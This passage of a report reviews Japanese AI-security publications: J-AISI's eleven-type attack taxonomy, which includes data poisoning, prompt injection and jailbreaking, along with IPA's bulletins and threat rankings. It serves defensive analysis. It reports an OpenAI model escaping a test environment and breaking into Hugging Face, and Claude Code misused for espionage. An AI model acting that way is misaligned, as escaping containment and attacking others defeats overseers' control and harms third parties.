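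The panel cites an online game in which Japan's National Institute of Informatics invited people to attack language models. Of some 58,000 entries, 8,911, or about 15%, were successful attacks. This is good evidence that people can get past a model's defences with words alone. It isn't a failure rate for AI products in general, since players in a game can keep trying and face no consequences if they are caught.

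The biggest gap in the draft is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The panel left them out because the technology was changing too fast to settle on a list of threats, and only summarised foreign work on them in an appendix. That was defensible in December 2025 but soon became outdated. In IPA's June 2026 bulletin, the first item on protecting AI systems, dated 16 March, concerns a flaw through which an AI agent could leak spreadsheet data.

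The panel also declined to say who is responsible for dealing with any given threat, and left organisations to choose reasonable precautions. The guideline is voluntary, but following it could help an organisation in court. Japanese law protects trade secrets only if their owner has managed them as secrets, and the panel thought that data in an AI system with these precautions would meet that condition even if it leaked. The data would still have to be useful and not publicly known.

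### How far to trust the official account

The official documents clearly show that ministries adopted YATA-Shield on 18 May, but not whether operators now install fixes any faster. The checks and audits the government promised could show that, if it publishes the results.

IPA is also poorly placed to judge government policy on AI security. METI, its supervising ministry, co-signed the notice to infrastructure operators and was to set up the "top gun" team. IPA's own staff also take part in YATA-Shield through J-AISI's secretariat. This doesn't make IPA's account inaccurate, but it may be less willing to correct METI than it was to correct OpenAI's claim about the bar exam in the 2025 edition.

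The official sources express one government view, so they don't corroborate one another when they agree. METI cites IPA's Ten Major Threats in its April slides, and IPA reports METI's policies in the white paper. The annual report of the communications ministry (総務省), *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), describes AI as a help to defenders and a means of faster, larger attacks, in much the same terms as the May notice, which the ministry had co-signed.

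Outside commentators mostly support the emphasis on basic precautions. Three days after the package came out, 坂本 of the Daiwa Institute of Research, a private think tank, concluded that companies needed to change their mindset and move faster, but that the essential measures were the same as before. He also wrote that no decisive remedy existed yet. Computer Weekly quoted a commentator named Nishiyama, who similarly said that the principles of good security had not changed much with more capable AI. Both views suggest that the familiar advice in the notices is sensible and that the package could reduce the danger but not remove it.

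Masaaki Taira leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, and his party had called on the government for emergency measures. "We must involve Big Tech," he said in Adnkronos' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026). His remark concerns the part of the package that Japan controls least. Ministries can ask a power company to install fixes, but to get the models that find the flaws, they need the cooperation of American firms and perhaps of the American government.

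None of these commentators measured results, and the attacks of autumn 2026 are weak evidence of whether YATA-Shield worked. It was aimed at infrastructure, government systems and software vendors, while the victims included many other companies. The press counts also do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, and nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded without YATA-Shield. The government did add an emergency package less than six months after its May measures, which shows that it thought those measures were not enough.

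## Guides, bulletins and an expert vote from IPA and the AI Safety Institute

IPA also publishes work on AI between editions of the white paper, some of it jointly with J-AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute. The guide to attacks on AI draws on academic papers, the news bulletin mostly on company announcements and press reports, and the Ten Major Threats on the opinions of specialists.

### A small institute with an advisory role

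The Japanese government set up J-AISI in February 2024, after Britain and the United States had founded similar institutes. It mainly supports the government by studying AI safety and developing evaluation methods and standards. It is also a hub for Japanese companies and universities in the field and works with its counterparts abroad.

J-AISI calls itself a virtual organisation. The Cabinet Office and 12 other government bodies, including the police and the defence ministry, oversee its work. Five public research bodies and agencies, including IPA, have partnership agreements with it. Its secretariat, housed in IPA, has six teams, one of which handles security.

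In March 2026 J-AISI's secretariat had about 30 people, including part-timers. By J-AISI's count, the American institute had about 60 and the British one about 200. The cabinet's basic plan for AI, adopted in December 2025, called for roughly doubling J-AISI's staff immediately. That may be difficult, because AI specialists are scarce and limits on public-sector pay make it harder to attract them. J-AISI also complained that its many partners and layers of governance keep it from reacting quickly, which is a drawback for its role in Project YATA-Shield. J-AISI's annual report has no budget figure.

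J-AISI planned to give technical support to the government's investigations under the AI Promotion Act, and to supply information that would help others keep high-risk AI products off the market. Its guides are voluntary, and none of its listed tasks involves approving AI products, inspecting developers or punishing anyone.

J-AISI was also still building its ability to test AI. It had taken part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, and in October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. But in March 2026 it still listed the ability to run its own evaluations as a goal. It wanted to set up an environment for third-party testing, then use it to study how people might misuse the most advanced models. Within weeks, Britain's institute published such tests of Anthropic's new model.

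### What connects it to the white paper

Some people work for both IPA and J-AISI. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a slide presentation on AI incidents, lists Nimura as chief researcher at J-AISI and a member of an AI group in IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center. J-AISI's attack guide also lists both affiliations for its three authors. Neither document places any of them in IPA's security centre, which produces the white paper.

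In March 2026, however, the security centre and J-AISI jointly issued the security tips for AI users, which eight outside experts and ten industry groups had reviewed. The five pieces of advice include keeping trade secrets out of cloud-based chatbots and double-checking any request for a large payment, even if the caller looks genuine.

IPA also refers readers of the white paper's 2025 edition to J-AISI's guides for details of red teaming. The two bodies share staff, publish together and cite each other's work. This does not prove that J-AISI's staff wrote the white paper's AI section, but agreement between the white paper and a J-AISI guide is only weak evidence that either is right, since both may come from the same small group of people.

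### The guide to known attacks

J-AISI published a short list of known attacks on AI systems in March 2025 and a detailed version in English that June. The Japanese translation, *AI システムを守る*, is 57 pages long. Naoto Kiribuchi, Kengo Zenitani and Takayuki Semitsu of J-AISI and IPA wrote it for people who know little about AI security, especially ordinary security staff. The communications ministry's expert panel on AI security used the short version as a reference at its first meeting.

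The paper collects attacks from existing surveys and frameworks, including those of NIST, the American standards agency, and from recent conference papers. It places each attack on a diagram of a typical AI system. The diagram has a training environment, where developers build and adjust the model, and an operating environment, where people use it. The paper then groups similar attacks into eleven types, lettered A to K, and links each type to the harm it can do.

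The table sorts the types by the point at which the attacker gets in.

| Stage | Type | In plain terms | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | C. Model poisoning | Tampering with the model or its training program | Faulty explanations, wasted computing power |
| | D. Data poisoning | Planting bad data in the training set | Wrong output |
| | J. Fine-tuning attack | Misusing later training of the model | Bypassed safeguards |
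| Adopting an outside model | I. Code injection | Hiding harmful code in a shared model | System takeover |
| Operation | A. Model extraction | Copying a model by questioning it | Leak of the model |
| | B. Training-data information gathering | Finding out what the model learned from | Leak of training data |
| | E. Evasion | Input designed to cause a mistake | Wrong output, faulty explanations |
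| | F. Sponge attack | Input designed to use up resources | Wasted computing power |
| | G. Prompt stealing | Working out a user's request from the output | Leak of user input |
| | H. Prompt injection | Input that makes the model misbehave | Six effects, from leaks to system takeover |
| | K. Rowhammer | Interfering with memory chips | Leak of the model, wrong output |

The Japanese classification groups attacks by technique rather than by the attacker's aim. It counts "jailbreaking", the common word for getting past a model's safeguards, as prompt injection because the technique is usually the same. NIST sorts attacks partly by aim, so model poisoning appears under three separate codes in its scheme. The Japanese classification is easier to use, especially for someone who has to decide what to defend against and doesn't yet know what an attacker would want.

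The guide also sorts eleven kinds of impact by the three standard goals of information security. Five harm confidentiality: leaks of the model, its training data, application details, users' input and internal data. Four harm integrity: wrong output, faulty explanations, bypassed safeguards and system takeover. Damage to internal data harms both integrity and availability, and wasted computing power harms availability. The guide singles out system takeover because it makes almost any further attack possible, including ordinary hacking.

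Prompt injection can lead to six of the eleven impacts, more than any other type of attack, which is a good reason to deal with it early. A company can also start from the harm it fears most and look up the attacks that cause it, but the lookup table is incomplete. It links leaks of training data only to attack type B, while the more detailed table also links them to types C, D and J.

The classification is built from research papers, so it shows which attacks are possible but not how often they happen. Each of the eleven types gets a letter, whether criminals use it regularly or it has only been tried in a laboratory. The authors cite only one paper each for prompt stealing and code injection, and much of the other evidence comes from experiments on older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. For real cases, the authors point to ATLAS, a database from the American non-profit MITRE that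 links techniques to documented incidents.

The guide also leaves out ordinary hacking. It assumes that an organisation has already secured its network, and it excludes the theft of a model by breaking into a server. That keeps the guide short, but the flaws IPA listed in the 2025 edition of the white paper suggested that AI systems were weakest against this kind of attack. A company that relied only on the guide could therefore prepare for rowhammer attacks while leaving its database unprotected.

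IPA sets clearer priorities in the tips for AI users. It tells ordinary users of generative AI that they seldom need to worry about data poisoning, because a few large companies train the models, but that they should watch for indirect prompt injection.

### Evaluating AI safety

J-AISI's guide to evaluating AI safety covers how an organisation can check its own system. The current version, 1.20, dates from 7 July 2026. It takes its broad definition of AI safety, which IPA quotes, from the government's AI Guidelines for Business. Security is therefore only one part of what an organisation should check.

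J-AISI intends the guide as a list of viewpoints for designing tests and a common language for explaining the results within a company or to its customers. In version 1.10, from March 2025, J-AISI added material on AI that handles images and sound as well as text. A companion guide explains red teaming and includes the procedure and results from a trial on a prototype system.

J-AISI acknowledged that turning the guides into tests takes expertise and much trial and error, so in September 2025 it released free software with ready-made test data, which companies can adapt. About ten companies joined a task force to say what was missing. The software probably helps a small company more than another revision of the guide would, though J-AISI has not published how many companies use it.

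Nimura argued that testing before release cannot catch every failure, because an AI system's behaviour depends on real users, real data and the tools connected to it. He proposed judging organisations on whether they can find a faulty component quickly and stop it without stopping the whole service. J-AISI's incident-response framework of January 2026, which is still conceptual, is based on this idea. Nimura also called for an early-warning network through which organisations would share signs of trouble.

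J-AISI's annual report of 31 March 2026 mainly records its activities, such as trials with more than 30 organisations in fields including robotics and healthcare. The report provides good evidence of what J-AISI did during the year, but little evidence of whether anyone's AI became safer.

The report's plans may matter more. J-AISI intends to collect and assess information on AI incidents and share it with the government. If it does this consistently, it could show roughly which attacks actually happen in Japan, information its attack guide lacks.

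### The AI security bulletin

IPA's AI security bulletin, *AIセキュリティ短信*, is a collection of short news summaries with links to the sources. It has grown quickly.

| Issue | Length | Items | Period mainly covered | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 pages | 6 | June to August 2025 | 2 April 2026 |
| March 2026 | 19 pages | 26 | December 2025 to March 2026 | 2 April 2026 |
| June 2026 | 46 pages | 59 | March to June 2026 | 26 June 2026 |
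| August 2026 | 58 pages | 53 | 8 June to 10 August 2026 | 7 September 2026 |

IPA's AI security bulletin seems to have started as a handout. In an afterword to *AIセキュリティ短信 2025年 9月号* (2026), the editors thanked readers who had commented on a draft sent out before a discussion meeting. J-AISI was holding such meetings on AI security with experts and industry groups at the time. The September issue became public about seven months after the events it covers, on the same day as *AIセキュリティ短信 2025年 12月号* (2026) and the March issue. So for most of fiscal 2025, the bulletin made up for the white paper's delay only for people on the mailing list.

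Since then it has been much faster. The June issue came out 17 days after its latest item, and the August issue four weeks after the end of the period it covered. By comparison, the 2026 white paper appeared almost 18 months after the start of the fiscal year it covers.

AI has advanced so quickly that one claim in IPA's tips for AI users was out of date when they were published. The tips, published in March 2026 but labelled as a December 2025 edition, told readers that AI could not yet find sophisticated, unexpected vulnerabilities. But IPA's *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 3 月号* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had found more than 500 serious and previously unknown flaws in open-source software by early February. IPA commented there that AI might be close to overtaking people at this work. The outdated claim was IPA's reason for advising users to keep up ordinary security measures,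 though the advice itself was still sound.

IPA's view of the threat also changed between issues. In September 2025 the editors wrote that AI was making existing attacks more efficient, but that it would be an overstatement to say a wholly new type of threat had appeared. In August 2026 IPA described AI agents that go beyond their instructions as a new type of threat actor. Its main example was an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The model carried out about 17,600 operations over the whole campaign.

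That case appears under the new fourth heading, "AI safety", which IPA based on the definition in J-AISI's evaluation guide and which covers eight of the 53 items. The case does not fit well under the other three headings, which come from the Cybersecurity Strategy. Those are for cases where somebody is attacking or defending, and nobody had told the OpenAI model to attack Hugging Face.

Every issue in the table carries a disclaimer that the summaries follow their sources and that IPA does not guarantee "the accuracy, validity or other qualities" of the content. IPA used AI to help write the August summaries, although outside experts also checked that issue. The summaries can contain small errors. In March, for example, IPA dated an Anthropic defence against jailbreaking to 30 January 2026, but the sources listed under the item give 9 January 2026 for that system and 30 January 2025 for its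 predecessor.

The number of items also does not measure danger. IPA filled part of the June issue with product launches, including a Google shopping service and a version of Claude for lawyers, reasoning that new products bring new risks. The August issue is more selective and much easier to assess. Its summary labels each example by the kind of source behind it, such as an official announcement, an attack a security company observed, or a demonstration in a test environment. Readers can see, for example, that a weakness in ten of eleven AI coding tools was found in a laboratory rather than in real break-ins.

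The bulletin is the better source for recent events, but a poor replacement for the rest of the white paper, because it has no regular incident counts to compare from year to year and most of its items concern foreign companies and research. It is most useful for checking whether something in the white paper is still true.

### The Ten Major Threats 2026

Each year, IPA selects candidate threats from the previous year's incidents, and a committee of researchers, company security staff and other specialists votes on which ones make its list of Ten Major Threats. The committee had about 200 members for the 2025 list, according to Trend Micro's *選考会委員が読み解く「情報セキュリティ10大脅威 2025」のポイントは?* (2025). IPA publishes separate lists for organisations and individuals.

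No threat on the organisations' list for 2025 was specifically about AI. In 2026 "cyber risks surrounding the use of AI" entered at third place, behind ransomware and attacks through suppliers, which had held the top two places for four years. Attacks on software vulnerabilities fell to fourth as a result.

The new entry is broad. IPA's guide to the list, *情報セキュリティ 10 大脅威 2026 解説書［組織編］* (2026), describes it as covering employees who paste confidential data into chatbots, people who trust invented answers, criminals who use AI to write better phishing messages, and flaws in AI products. A committee member worried about any one of these could vote for the same item. If IPA had offered them as separate candidates, each might have ranked lower or missed the list.

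IPA warns that the ranking does not show how dangerous a threat is or which one an organisation should tackle first, because members vote for the threats they each think had a large effect on society. A company that has just learned of a flaw in its own software should fix it, wherever that type of threat ranks.

The vote is good evidence of what Japanese security specialists were worried about after 2025. A new entry in third place is a large change, and it probably helps security staff get money and attention from their managers. But the vote doesn't measure how many organisations AI harmed or what it cost them, and the constant news about AI in 2025 may have influenced members' choices.

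IPA's examples suggest a gap between concern about AI and recorded damage. Under ransomware, it describes the attack on the drinks company Asahi, which may have exposed about 1.91 million items of data and stopped electronic ordering for about two months. The retailer Askul lost about 720,000 items of customer data in another attack. The main cases under AI include nothing of that size. They are a survey, a Texas lawyer who cited non-existent precedents, the students who hacked a mobile carrier, and a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have leaked company data. IPA notes that the students used AI only to help write their program.

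The survey, by the security company LayerX, found that 77% of users pasted data into generative AI tools, most of them through accounts their employers did not manage. It shows how easily data could leak but does not show how much leaked. IPA also uses the 77% figure in the tips for AI users, so the two publications are not independent evidence on this point.

A separate column describes the most serious case, in which Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool for espionage, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. In the same column, IPA concluded that AI was for now mainly amplifying existing threats. If so, some of the damage from AI is probably recorded under other entries, since a ransomware attack that began with an AI-written email still counts as ransomware.

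The ranking also predates the events that most changed Japanese policy. The 2026 list mainly reflects events in 2025, and IPA published its guide to the organisations' list in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.
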